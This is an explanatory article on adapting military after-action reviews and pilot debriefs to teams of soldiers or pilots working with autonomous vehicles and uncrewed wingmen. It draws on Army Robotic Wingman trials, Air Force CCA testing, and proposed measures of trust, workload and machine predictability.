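# After-Action Reviews for Manned-Unmanned Teams: Debriefing People Who Work with Autonomous Systems

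## After-action reviews and teams of people and autonomous machines

An after-action review (AAR) is a structured discussion, held after a task, in which a team works out what it had planned, what happened, why, and what to keep or change. The U.S. Army developed the method in the 1970s for units to use after training exercises. It has since spread widely, and *After Action Review* (Ruiz, 2018), a guide for teams that do dangerous work under time pressure, lists users in medicine, policing and firefighting and at NASA. Pilots and clinicians usually call it a debrief.

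Armed forces now test teams that include autonomous systems, which are machines that choose some of their own actions based on what they sense, within limits people have set. These teams inherit the after-action review, which was designed for all-human teams, and how it works is easiest to see first in that setting.

### The questions, and the order in which a team takes them

The U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports*, an appendix to a training circular for chaplains, lists all the questions: what should have occurred, what did occur, why, how to reinforce the successes, and how to remedy the deficiencies. Soldiers shorten the last two to "sustain" and "improve."

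*Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), a history of the method published by the Army's behavioral research institute, lists only three questions: what happened, why, and how to do better. It leaves the plan to the leader's opening remarks. The longer list is more useful because a team that has not settled what should have happened has nothing to judge its mission against. In the U.S. Army's *The Leader’s Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), the facilitator, who leads the review, likewise begins with an overview of what was supposed to happen.

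Morrison and Meliza give an invented case. A tank platoon fails to provide covering fire, and the enemy destroys a second platoon as it crosses open ground. In the review, the company first establishes that its plan implied a task for the first platoon: to hold a position from which it could see the enemy and shoot if the second platoon came under attack. Then it emerges that the first platoon reached that position late. The company looks for ways to tie covering fire to movement, and picks one or more to use next time. (A thorough facilitator would also ask why the platoon was late. The example stops short of that.)

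The facilitator asks open questions about each significant event, collects several viewpoints on it, and turns to causes only after the group agrees on the facts. In the Army's formal reviews, the facilitator usually comes from outside the unit, has observed and helped control the exercise, and spends considerable time assembling data beforehand. A formal review takes 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, about an hour for a company, and about two hours for a battalion. Informal reviews need far less preparation, and a small team can finish one in minutes.

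### From the umpire's verdict to guided discovery

Two older practices shaped the after-action review, one as a model and the other as an example of what to avoid. The model was the group interview used by S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian in the Second World War. Marshall found that he could not reconstruct battles from official records, so he gathered the survivors as soon as a fight ended and led them through it as a group, question by question. According to Morrison and Meliza, he and his colleagues had held more than 2,000 of these interviews in the European theater alone by the end of the war.

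Until the 1970s, the Army usually gave feedback through a "performance critique." Human umpires decided who had won a mock battle by weighing factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the fighting stopped, the senior umpire lectured the unit on what it had done wrong. Soldiers often did not believe the critique because it rested on one person's opinion, and they resented its tone.

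Better measurement made the after-action review (AAR) possible. In 1973 the Army fielded a training system called SCOPES, which put a six-power telescope on each rifle and a number on each helmet. A soldier who had an opponent in the sights fired a blank and called out the opponent's number to a controller, and a controller on the other side declared the casualty. The system was crude, but it gave both sides an account of who had shot whom that did not depend on an umpire's impressions. During early trials of such systems, soldiers began meeting on their own to work out what had happened, and Army researchers turned these meetings into the AAR procedure. Laser equipment replaced the telescopes in the 1980s, and the National Training Center in California, where large units fight a resident opposing force, made the AAR its main form of feedback.

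The Army described the method in 1993 in Training Circular 25-20, *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews*. In a passage Morrison and Meliza quote, the circular defines an after-action review as a professional discussion that compares a unit's performance with set standards. Soldiers "discover for themselves" what took place and the reasons for it, then work out how to keep doing what went well and fix what didn't.

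The core of an after-action review is that participants "discover for themselves" what happened and why. Morrison and Meliza contrast this with the older critique, in which soldiers listen defensively while the leader goes through their errors. In a review, the soldiers reconstruct the sequence of events together, and discussion runs both ways. The review uses objective indicators instead of judgment to establish what happened, and it draws on the participants and their opponents, as well as the exercise staff, to explain why. This last difference explains most of the others. For example, an umpire on a hill can see that a platoon halted, but only the platoon leader can tell the group that a garbled radio message seemed to order the halt.

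Self-discovery has limits even in Morrison and Meliza's account. They call it *guided* discovery, and the facilitator may ask leading questions, so what participants conclude depends a good deal on what the facilitator already believes went wrong. The early Army studies found the new training programs effective overall but did not evaluate the review separately, so they did not establish whether the discussion itself contributed to the results. Later experiments on debriefing have tried to fill this gap.

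L. E. Word, a senior observer at the National Training Center, urged units to include the opposing force in the review, because the enemy knew things the unit could not: how the unit's moves had looked from the other side and what losses the unit had inflicted. As training moved into networked simulators, software often played the enemy. Morrison and Meliza observed in 1999 that most such exercises had no human opponent who could take part in the review. So the Army had already encountered a participant that could affect the battle but could not be questioned afterwards, although that participant was on the opposing side.

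The Army still wants reviews to lead participants to discover for themselves how to perform tasks better, according to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), which announces its current guide, Training Circular 7-0.1. The announcement also lists immediate retraining where needed, changes to standing procedures, and a written record that other units can use as steps that should follow a review.

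### The fighter pilots' debrief

Fighter squadrons follow a stricter pattern. Four jets may cover a hundred miles in a few minutes, and each pilot sees only part of the fight, so the debrief begins by reconstructing it. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) outlines the military sequence, in which team members review the mission alone, then meet and review it as a group, using video, radio recordings, and a history of events such as a change of objective.

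The pilots then choose the errors that mattered. A long flight contains dozens of small mistakes, most without consequence, and a debrief that treated them all alike would bury the two or three that decided the outcome. For each one chosen, the group decides where it arose:

- In an error of perception, the pilot did not see, hear or correctly read something that was there to be noticed.
- In an error of decision, the pilot had the right picture and chose badly.
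- In an error of execution, the choice was sound and the pilot carried it out poorly.

Suppose a pilot attacks the wrong one of two enemy aircraft. If the radar display showed both clearly and the pilot mixed them up, the error was one of perception, and the remedy is a better habit of scanning the display. If the pilot knew which was which but went for the less dangerous one, the error was one of decision, and the remedy is to study tactics. If the pilot picked the right target but locked the radar onto its neighbor, the error was one of execution, and the remedy is to practice with the switches. The debrief ends with a lesson specific enough for the pilot to apply on the next flight.

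This puts errors back at the center of the discussion, as in the old critique, which the Army's reformers did not want. The pilots' version does not turn into a lecture because the people who made the errors help to find and classify them, using recordings that everyone can see, and because seniority counts for little during the review. Ruiz's first rule for any such team is that there is no rank in the review, although an organizational structure remains.

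### Mixed teams and levels of control

In a manned-unmanned team, or mixed team, people and at least one uncrewed vehicle or aircraft depend on each other to do a task. The Army uses the term a little more broadly. In *Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, Brewer, Cerame and colleagues define manned-unmanned teaming as the synchronization of soldiers, crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and sensors. Their example is the Robotic Wingman program, in which soldiers in a crewed vehicle work with an armed robotic vehicle in joint gunnery.

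Machines vary widely in how much they do for themselves. At one end, a person watches a video feed and controls the steering and throttle remotely. Further along, a person marks waypoints on a map and the vehicle follows them. At the far end, the person gives a goal and the software works out how to reach it. Shield AI (2026), which makes such software for aircraft, contrasts its product Hivemind with a traditional autopilot that follows a preplanned route. It says Hivemind can reroute around a no-fly zone or respond to unexpected conditions without human intervention. The company is describing its own product, but the distinction is sound.

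One vehicle can pass through all of these levels of control in an afternoon. A crew might steer its robot by hand through a narrow gate, send it by waypoints to the foot of a ridge, then leave it to find its own way around fallen trees to the top. Control authority, meaning who is steering or deciding at a given moment, has then shifted twice. If the robot ends up in a ditch, the review first has to establish which handovers had taken place.

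A single scale of automation is also too simple. A 2000 model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which Brewer and colleagues cite, separates gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allows a different degree of automation for each. For example, a robotic vehicle may use software alone to find and track targets while a soldier makes every decision to fire. These stages are similar to the pilots' perception, decision and execution, so a debriefing team can in principle ask whether a person or a machine performed each one.

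Researchers often use three ideas from the study of human performance when they discuss such teams. The first, *situation awareness*, is perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. For example, a vehicle commander with full situation awareness sees the robot stop, realizes that smoke is blocking its sensors, and expects it to stay put until the smoke clears. A commander with only the first part sees the robot stop but doesn't know why or what it will do next.

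A *mental model* is a person's working understanding of how a teammate, machine or task behaves. The same commander could predict the robot's next move only by knowing roughly how smoke affects it. A mental model is *shared* when team members understand these things in the same way. Gu and colleagues treat the review as a way to build a shared model, because people who have gone over a mission together are better able to predict each other the next time.

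*Calibrated trust* is reliance on a machine that matches how reliable it is in a given situation. A driver who lets a robot cross open desert unwatched but takes the controls in a village may have well-calibrated trust, if the robot is dependable in the desert and performs poorly in the village. More trust is therefore not always better. Human-factors researchers worry both about crews who use a machine where it fails and about crews who refuse to use it where it works.

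### Uncrewed wingmen by December 2026

The most advanced publicly known American effort in the air is the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, which is buying uncrewed jets to fly and fight with crewed fighters. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44 Fury. Both are in flight test, and the Air Force has ordered both into production.

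The YFQ-44A made its first test flight in October 2025, and Anduril stressed that the aircraft flew semiautonomously (Losey, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*, 2025). By February 2026, one of the jets had switched in mid-flight between two companies' autonomy software, Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice, and completed test tasks with each (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs*, 2026). Anyone reconstructing such a flight now has to know which program was running, as well as whether the machine was in control.

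Crewed fighters flew alongside both types in the summer of 2026 without controlling them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a test in early October in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter issued high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. This is a mixed team in the full sense because the pilot decided what the other aircraft should accomplish, while its software determined much of how to do it.

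*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that later that month Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and through tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026), citing Shield AI, gives the date as October 26. News of a weapons test over the Mojave Desert came on December 1. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a target that existed only digitally.

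Two days later the program reached its first large exercise, Emerald Flag, a test event that the Air Force's 96th Test Wing has led since 2020. Flight trackers followed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s on their way to the exercise as they flew some 1,785 miles from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall in Florida. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, call the event the first chance to pair the program's aircraft with crewed fighters in a larger operational scenario. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* describes the trials as the largest so far for the four aircraft. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a comparable aircraft from outside the program, had taken part in a large Pacific exercise earlier in the year.

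The Air Force expects the CCAs to enter operational service toward the end of the decade and wants at least 500 of them by 2032. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the unit preparing them for service, said in September that their part in Emerald Flag would be small. He expected it to yield "intangibles like trust in the CCA," and considered those lessons as important as the technical ones, such as whether the radio and the button a pilot pushes to designate a target work properly.

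## Where a review designed for a human crew falls short

In 2019, researchers on the U.S. Army's Robotic Wingman program wrote that nobody had yet developed an after-action review for teams of people and machines. They noted that soldiers knew well how to review a human team, but that the Army's methods did not account for an uncrewed vehicle that shared the work.

A review designed for a human crew relies on people explaining what they did. When a robot stops on its own, nobody in the room made that decision, so nobody can explain it as they would their own actions. This gap is easy to overlook because the rest of the review can look ordinary, with the facilitator going through the mission and crew members explaining their part in it.

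### What the discussion takes for granted

An ordinary review depends on memory. Each crew member saw part of the mission, and the facilitator combines their accounts. An autonomous system instead leaves a time-stamped log of what it sensed, inferred, decided and did, along with the commands it received. The log contains only what engineers chose to record, and the human members can't always fill the gaps because they may have been looking elsewhere.

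In *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of a February panel held by the Air & Space Forces Association, Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's purchases of fighters and uncrewed wingmen, describes how pilots responded to the controls for these wingmen. At first they wanted to see everything and direct every small action. After watching the software do a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it broader instructions. The designers had hoped for this change, but it suggests that the more pilots trust an uncrewed aircraft, the less they will have to say about it in the review afterwards.

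The facilitator also expects people to say what they were trying to do, as a platoon leader can after a mistaken halt. A robot that halts may have detected an obstacle, lost its radio link, reached a boundary on its map or broken down, and all four look the same from the vehicle behind. Crew members may guess the reason by imagining themselves in the robot's place, but this is a poor method. In *Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams*, a presentation for the Army Research Laboratory, Brewer (2023) points out that people and machines think, decide and act differently and on very different time scales.

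People can also answer follow-up questions. A pilot who says that two aircraft looked alike might, when pressed, remember not having checked the radar display. With an autonomous system's log, someone has to know which data would settle each question, then find and interpret them.

Finally, a review assumes that talking about a mistake changes whoever made it. In the Mitchell Institute's *CCA and Pilots*, a podcast from shortly before the first prototype wingman flew, former F-15 pilot Ray O'Mara says he can be fairly confident that a colleague will absorb what they learn in a debrief, and wonders whether a machine offers the same opportunity. Mike Benitez of the software maker Shield AI says that if the software changes only every three or six weeks, an error the pilots debriefed yesterday will happen again today. Until the update arrives, people have to work around the error. Then, O'Mara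 adds, they all have to learn how the new version behaves.

Human crews also fall short of these standards. They forget, make up reasons after the fact and ignore good advice. But facilitators have decades of practice handling those failings, and the method already allows for some of them, for example by asking several people about the same event.

### Two crews at Fort Benning, October 2018

*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes the first service members to operate the Robotic Wingman, who spent a week with it at Fort Benning, Georgia. They worked in two crews, one of soldiers and one of Marines, each with four service members and an engineer. The engineer drove the Humvee that carried the crew, and the service members controlled a second, uncrewed Humvee that carried a gun. One drove the robot remotely, one aimed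 and fired its gun, one searched for targets through a long-range sight, and the commander authorized each engagement.

All four Marines had deployed in support of combat operations, and the four soldiers were cavalry scouts who had already qualified in similar gunnery. Each run had seven engagements, each worth up to 100 points. The crews did some runs without ammunition, some with blanks, and some with live rounds from a stationary robot. They held a group after-action review every day.

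The researchers compiled a list of 32 problems from recordings of the crews at work. They classed 24 as technical errors, four as team coordination problems, three as usability problems and one as a lack of training. The robot lost contact with its operator, and video froze or blurred. The gun misfired, and in one live run it went on firing after the gunner released the safety switch. One of the usability problems nearly caused a collision with a safety vehicle, when an operator reversed the robot with its control sensitivity set to 100.

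The crews could hardly have explained one of these problems by talking among themselves. On the first day, in both crews, the gun jumped when the gunner switched it to fire. The developers had not considered that gunners normally disarm the weapon after every engagement, and even between targets in the same engagement. When a gunner disarmed the gun and then pressed the palm switch on the handle to move it, the system entered a "surveillance mode," which raised the gun but left the camera where it was. Switching back and forth therefore moved both the gun and the camera, which shook the gunner's picture.

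The mode worked as designed, and the gunners followed their drill. The engineers dealt with the problem by disabling the mode. The researchers nonetheless list the first day's jumps as technical errors.

Other observations stayed ambiguous. At one point, crew members noticed that the icon for their own command vehicle had stopped moving on the map. The developers gave three possible causes, all consistent with what the crew remembered: the robotic software had stopped working, the radio link had dropped, or the system had lost track of its position.

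The reviews did bring out useful comments about trust. Several crew members said that losing contact with the robot had damaged their trust in it, and that they felt unsafe with such an unreliable weapon. When the link failed, the display gave an error message without instructions for restoring it. The robot's operators often felt that they had too little to do. Nobody complained of too much information, and the crews asked for more. These comments are good evidence of how the crews felt and why, but they don't show whether the crews' trust was well calibrated, since that also depends on how often the equipment failed and under what conditions.

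The scores were not much help in identifying causes either. In the Marines' last live run, the screen froze and the gun kept firing during the sixth engagement, which still earned 80 points, enough to qualify. The Marines scored zero in the third and fifth engagements of the same run, but the list of problems has no entry for either. Sometimes the scores did match the listed problems. In the soldiers' live run that day, the gun jumped upward during the first two engagements, which scored 50 and 53.

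Two crews in their first week with a prototype can't represent mixed teams in general. The robot also had very little autonomy. The gunners aimed by remote control throughout because a feature that automatically swings the gun toward a target wasn't accurate enough to use on the real vehicle. The Fort Benning review therefore covered a fairly easy case, since most of the trouble came from equipment that didn't work, whereas a robot that picks its own route can do something unwelcome even when all its equipment is working.

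### Four crews at Fort Carson, 2020

The Army ran a larger experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, two years later. Soldiers from one platoon sat in modified armored vehicles and controlled robotic combat vehicles during live-fire gunnery. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) gives scores for four robotic-vehicle crews over seven engagements. A crew needs at least 70 points to qualify on an engagement.

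| Crew | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 299 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| 3 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 684 (printed) |
| 6 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 685 |

Crew 3's total looks like a misprint. Its seven scores add up to 689, which also fits the paper's average of 568.3 for the four crews.

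The table shows that crew 7 was in trouble and in which engagements, but not why. Brewer and colleagues explain that this was the least experienced crew and that it was slow both to identify and to destroy targets. The after-action reviews helped to identify such problems, but "slow to identify targets" is only a partial explanation. The gunner may have searched badly, the cameras may have given a poor picture, or the robot may have been in the wrong place. Crew 4's single zero is even less informative, since a late start, a jammed gun or a frozen screen could each have produced it.

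The soldiers' opinions of their equipment were much worse than a reader would expect from most of the scores. They rated their trust in the systems meant to give them situation awareness, such as 360-degree cameras, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 25.9 among the robotic vehicles' operators and 50.6 among the gunners. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, the operators gave the robotic vehicle 1.57 for trustworthiness and the gunners 3.50.

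The crews probably shot so well with equipment they trusted so little because they avoided relying on it. Even after substantial training, the soldiers chose to do many tasks manually, for reasons that included technical faults and a safety limit on the vehicle's speed when it drove itself. A crew that works this way can earn nearly full marks while making little use of the autonomy that the experiment was meant to test, so a review that started from the score would leave little to discuss.

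The gunners thought poorly of the software that drove the vehicle, although they had not used it themselves to control the vehicle. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. The gunners may also have formed their own opinion by watching the operators struggle. If opinions spread between crew members, an ordinary review could spread them further, because it brings everyone together to hear the most frustrated person speak. The facilitator would need an independent record of how the driving software had performed to compare with the complaints.

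In the after-action reviews, the soldiers gave safety and reliability as their main reasons for caution. The researchers add that the systems may have provided too little explanation when something went wrong. A soldier who saw a screen go blank and never learned why could not judge whether it would happen again.

The researchers also transcribed four gunnery runs and used software to sort the crews' words into categories. Perception words, such as "look" and "saw," made up roughly 6 to 8 percent of the talk in a typical run and about 4 percent in the lowest-scoring run, compared with about 2.7 percent in everyday language. Brewer and colleagues think such counts might indicate how well a crew is functioning. Four transcripts are far too few to tell, and poor performance could itself lower the count, since a crew that can't find its targets has less to say about seeing them.

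All the numbers from Fort Carson need this kind of caution. Twelve soldiers took part, eight of them as operators and gunners of the robotic vehicles. Their answers also varied widely; the operators' average of 25.9 has a standard deviation of 32.6. The vehicles were early prototypes, and soldiers might judge a finished product quite differently.

The experiment is more convincing as a demonstration that different kinds of evidence about the same team can conflict. The researchers conclude that performance alone "does not tell a full story." They wanted future reviews to include data from the robotic vehicles. For later experiments, they planned to use the Global After-Action Review Technology, a system under development for mixed gunnery teams.

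### Debriefing an uncrewed wingman

The Air Force has had the same difficulty with more autonomous machines and pilots who expect a more exacting debrief. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada, which is working out how to use the uncrewed CCA jets. At the February panel, he said that engineers studied the code and the results when the Air Force demonstrated the aircraft's autonomy software. His unit soon concluded that this would not work in a pilots' debrief. "We can't have the dude in the corner searching through the code," he said, as Pflughoeft quotes him in *Aerospace America*.

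The objection is partly about time. In *MIT Lincoln Laboratory's Human AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*, Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot who now works on debriefing tools, says that pilots could find the answers in the raw data themselves, but that a debrief may require dozens of them. If an engineer needed ten minutes for each answer, the work would take several hours, and the pilots would lose track of the discussion. The laboratory gave Jensen's unit a prototype assistant for answering such questions in early July 2026.

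In a debrief, Jensen said, pilots can look a wingman in the eye, ask why the wingman did something at a certain moment, and keep asking until they reach an error of perception, decision or execution. He wants to do the same with a CCA and called this the hard problem. Finding out what the aircraft did is easier. A recording may show that it turned left at a given second, but the pilots want to know whether it missed a threat on the right or saw the threat and misjudged it.

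Helfrich told the same audience that he considers the ability to debrief part of the weapon system he must deliver, along with the aircraft and its software. His staff were using a simulation laboratory to find out which commands and parts of the software's logic they could extract for pilots to examine.

Even deciding who should attend could become difficult. Jensen expects a CCA to pass between people during a mission, and potentially dozens of people to interact with it in a day. A pilot who took over an uncrewed jet halfway through a mission might not know what the previous pilot had told it to do. Helfrich said the aircraft would not have to take off or land at the same bases as crewed fighters. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, was less troubled by the distances. He pointed out that crewed aircraft already fly from scattered bases and meet in the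 air, and that the Air Force knows how to pass information among them.

The officers describing these needs are building the program, and at the time Jensen's unit was months away from receiving the aircraft for its own experiments. Their statements are good evidence that experienced pilots find the existing debrief inadequate for autonomous aircraft, but none of the officers offered data on whether a better debrief would improve the next mission.

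### The objection that the machine is a tool

A skeptic could reply that this overcomplicates the matter, because the machine is equipment and equipment isn't debriefed. On this view, the crew should review its own conduct in an ordinary after-action review and engineers should examine the machine separately, so that each group sticks to what it understands.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known advocate of treating such systems as tools. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that he wants designers to stop portraying machines as intelligent teammates and to think of them as powerful appliances under human control. One reason is that calling a machine a colleague blurs who is responsible. He also argues, in a passage quoted in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they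 could be exploiting what computers do better.

*Hitting the Books*, an extract from Shneiderman's book, also cites the researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who wrote that "robots fail as teammates." They argued that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect a human partner, and that people react badly when they don't get one.

In slides from a talk, Shneiderman (2021) calls for a "flight data recorder for every robot" so that investigators can study accidents and near misses. In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review of Shneiderman's book, Taylor (2022) notes that such records could also help assign legal liability and clear people who were wrongly blamed. Shneiderman's argument is about design in general, but it fits well with holding a separate technical investigation, as in civil aviation.

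A committee of the U.S. National Academies disagreed with this position in 2022. Its chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* accepts that a soldier's gun, helmet and map are not team members, however much the soldier relies on them. In the committee's view, the members of a team must have different roles in a common task and depend on what the others do. A machine that belongs to a team must also have some autonomy in carrying out its part. The committee points out that armed forces have long worked with animals, so a teammate need not be human, and that the word "teammate" does not imply equal authority or responsibility. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, other critics of the tool view similarly distinguish a teammate of humans from a human teammate.

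The committee concedes that current systems fall well short of being good teammates. For a review, though, whether a system counts as a teammate matters less than how much it and the crew depend on each other, and the problems at Fort Benning partly support both sides. An engineer can repair a blurred video feed without hearing the crew discuss its tactics. The skeptic's two separate reviews would be enough for faults like this, which make up much of the list.

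The jumping gun is different because the problem arose only from the combination of the gun and the crew's drill. Engineers who examined the gun alone would have found it working as designed, and a crew that examined only its own drill would have found nothing wrong. The engineers did solve the problem after reading the crews' comments, but they had to know what the gunners had been doing with the arming switch, and a gunner could easily leave that out of a complaint about a faulty gun.

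In another Fort Benning run, a commander had the robot moved to a spot where the gunner could not turn the weapon far enough left, and the crew had to repeat the engagement. The researchers classed this as team coordination, but the crew could not learn much from it without knowing how far the weapon could turn.

If there are two separate reviews, someone also has to decide which one should handle each problem. That person would have to know the cause beforehand, which is what the review is meant to find. This sorting becomes harder as the machine does more. When a fighter pilot gives an uncrewed jet a broad instruction and the jet does something unexpected, the instruction may have been unclear or the software may have interpreted it badly. Neither the pilot nor the engineer can tell which without the other's information.

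Heather Penney, a former fighter pilot who hosts the Mitchell Institute podcast, says people and machines that fight together "can't debrief separately." O'Mara agrees that they form one team but does not want pilots to analyze the software, since flying is already hard enough. He would leave that to specialists, as the Air Force did when it introduced the F-117 stealth fighter. Planning a route that kept the aircraft hidden from radar was so complicated that squadrons brought in electronic warfare officers to do it. These officers never flew in the single-seat aircraft, but the mission depended on them. Benitez expects that, at least at first, a company representative will sit in the debrief to explain what the aircraft did.

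This arrangement keeps the division of labor the skeptic wants while bringing both kinds of knowledge into the same discussion. But Shneiderman's concern about responsibility applies to it. With a representative in the corner answering as "CCA one," the group could easily agree that the aircraft made a mistake and move on without asking who instructed it, who wrote its software, or who decided it was ready to fly.

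## Before the mission: deciding what the machine is supposed to do

It is much easier before a mission than after it to establish who instructed a machine, which software it is running and who judged it ready. Every after-action review opens with the question of what should have happened, and that too is easier to settle beforehand. For people, training supplies part of the answer. A scout who loses radio contact knows roughly what the platoon expects, even if the order never mentioned it. A robot does what its software and settings provide for, and its crew may never have learned what that is.

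Suppose a robotic vehicle loses its radio link and stops in the middle of a road. If the team had agreed that it should stop, the machine behaved correctly, and the team can discuss why the route ran through an area of poor reception. If the team expected it to return to where it last had a signal, someone chose the wrong setting or the software failed. If nobody had considered what it should do, the group will probably judge the stop by its result, calling it prudent if the road stayed empty and a mistake if a truck came along.

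Before the machine moves, the team should write down the machine's task, when it should act alone, slow down, stop or signal for help, and who may take control of it. The team should also record the software version, because an update can change how the machine responds to the same order.

### What a gunnery score measures

Army gunnery has one of the most exact standards for a crew, and the pass mark of 70 points out of 100 at Fort Carson came from it. Task & Purpose's *The Army is standardizing how armor crews train and shoot* explains that tank crews work through six "tables" that run from a skills test and simulations to live-fire qualification.

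Since 2015 one manual, Training Circular 3-20.31, had covered several types of vehicle. The U.S. Army's *Training Circular 3-20.31-120 Gunnery* (2025) describes splitting that manual's standards among separate manuals for the Abrams tank, the Bradley fighting vehicle and crew-served weapons. None of the three is for robotic vehicles.

The standard is mostly a time limit. In the new four-target engagements, a tank crew must destroy all the targets in less than 57 seconds when defending and 59 when attacking. One defensive engagement has troops at 400 meters, a personnel carrier at 1,600, a stationary tank at 2,000 and a moving tank at 2,200. A comparable engagement from 1998 allowed 52 seconds, but its targets were closer, so the time limit means little without the ranges.

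Under the 1998 rules, a crew could pass after hitting three targets out of four, if it was quick enough. Now one missed target fails the engagement. But a five-point penalty for muddled fire commands can no longer fail a crew that killed its targets in time. This is reasonable if the aim is to reward fast, accurate shooting, but it makes a pass weaker evidence that the crew communicated well.

The U.S. Army specifies some of what a crew must do before it fires. *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* (2025) describes scripted prompts for the steps a crew must take to prepare for each engagement. The commander must also positively identify the target before ordering the crew to fire, to avoid shooting at friendly forces. A manned-unmanned team needs similar instructions for its machine.

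Before a tank crew shoots for score, the Army tries to rule out faults in the tank. In one test, the gunner aims with manual controls and fires with a manual mechanism to minimize the effect of flinching and jerking, so the result mainly reflects the accuracy of the tank's fire-control system. If the tank passes and the crew later misses, the evaluator has some reason to examine what the crew did.

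A robotic vehicle needs more of these separate checks because more equipment stands between the target and the person who fires. The table uses an invented crew that usually destroys four targets, one after another, in 55 seconds. It divides that time into stages and adds ten seconds to a different stage in each of three bad runs.

| Seconds spent on four targets | Usual run | Late detection | Slow data link | Slow operator |
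|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects the targets | 12 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| Pictures and commands cross the link | 4 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Operator decides and aims | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Gun responds and fires | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 55 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

All three bad runs miss the 57-second limit by the same amount. An evaluator with only a stopwatch would give them the same score and might send the crew for more gunnery practice after each one, even though practice would address the cause of only one.

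Timing each stage solves most of this problem, but not all of it. An operator may take ten extra seconds because the link delivered a blurred picture, and the delay is then counted as the operator's even though the equipment caused it. It would help to test the link and the detection software on their own before the mission, as the Army does with the tank's gun.

### Measures for the person, the machine and the team

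Researchers have proposed many measures that go beyond the score. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Huang, Cooke and colleagues, 2020), a report by Arizona State University and the Army Research Laboratory, suggests measures of a team's situation awareness, trust, workload and resilience (how the team copes with disruption). The report assumes a crew of seven in one vehicle. Two people operate that vehicle, two operate each of two robotic vehicles, and the seventh may command. The report derives many of the measures from how team members interact during the task.

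Workload is an example of why a team-level measure is worth having. Suppose both robots find targets at once, and the commander has to authorize every shot. The commander may be overloaded while the other six people wait. The team's average workload would look comfortable despite this bottleneck, which Huang and colleagues illustrate in their report.

The researchers had no working vehicle of this kind and no experienced robotic crews to study. They interviewed two Army majors and drew on earlier research. Some of their examples use mock data, and they say the measures still need empirical tests.

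In *Employing Manned and Autonomous Machines*, Cooley and Oswalt (2024) add measures for the machine. One compares the machine's picture of the situation with the actual situation. Others track how often it sends repeated or unnecessary data and how far its software has departed from a known baseline. They also propose *predictability*, meaning how confident a person can be, before the machine acts, that it will follow the guidance it has received. A team could measure this by asking the operator at set points what the machine will do next and counting the correct answers.

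Cooley and Oswalt also vary what they expect of the machine with its type of autonomy, and this affects how a reviewer can check it:

- A remotely controlled machine should do what the operator tells it. The reviewer can compare its movements with the commands.
- A machine that works alone under fixed rules should act as the operator expects. The reviewer needs the rules, and some evidence of what the operator expected.
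- A machine that adapts should find and take the actions the operator would have taken. The reviewer needs a judgment about what a competent person would have done, preferably one that the team wrote down before it knew the outcome.

They illustrate the need for such measures with an invented training mission in which a pilot leads ten uncrewed aircraft against a defended target. The mission succeeds, but the uncrewed aircraft fly in badly placed formations, and the pilot, who doesn't trust them, attacks too early. A debrief based only on the result would miss these problems.

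These measures are also proposals, and Cooley and Oswalt acknowledge that nobody has fielded them. The evidence about reliability is firmer. In *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) cite earlier research in which automation that was less than about 70 percent reliable could make its operators perform worse. That figure is a useful warning, but it doesn't establish how reliable a particular robot needs to be, since a vehicle that stopped for only 70 percent of pedestrians would be unusable.

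| Level | Measure | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Operator's response time after an alert | Proposed for mixed teams by Cooley and Oswalt |
| Machine | Reliability of the automation | Earlier research supports a rough minimum, according to Anania and colleagues |
| Machine | Match between its picture and the true situation; predictability | Proposed by Cooley and Oswalt |
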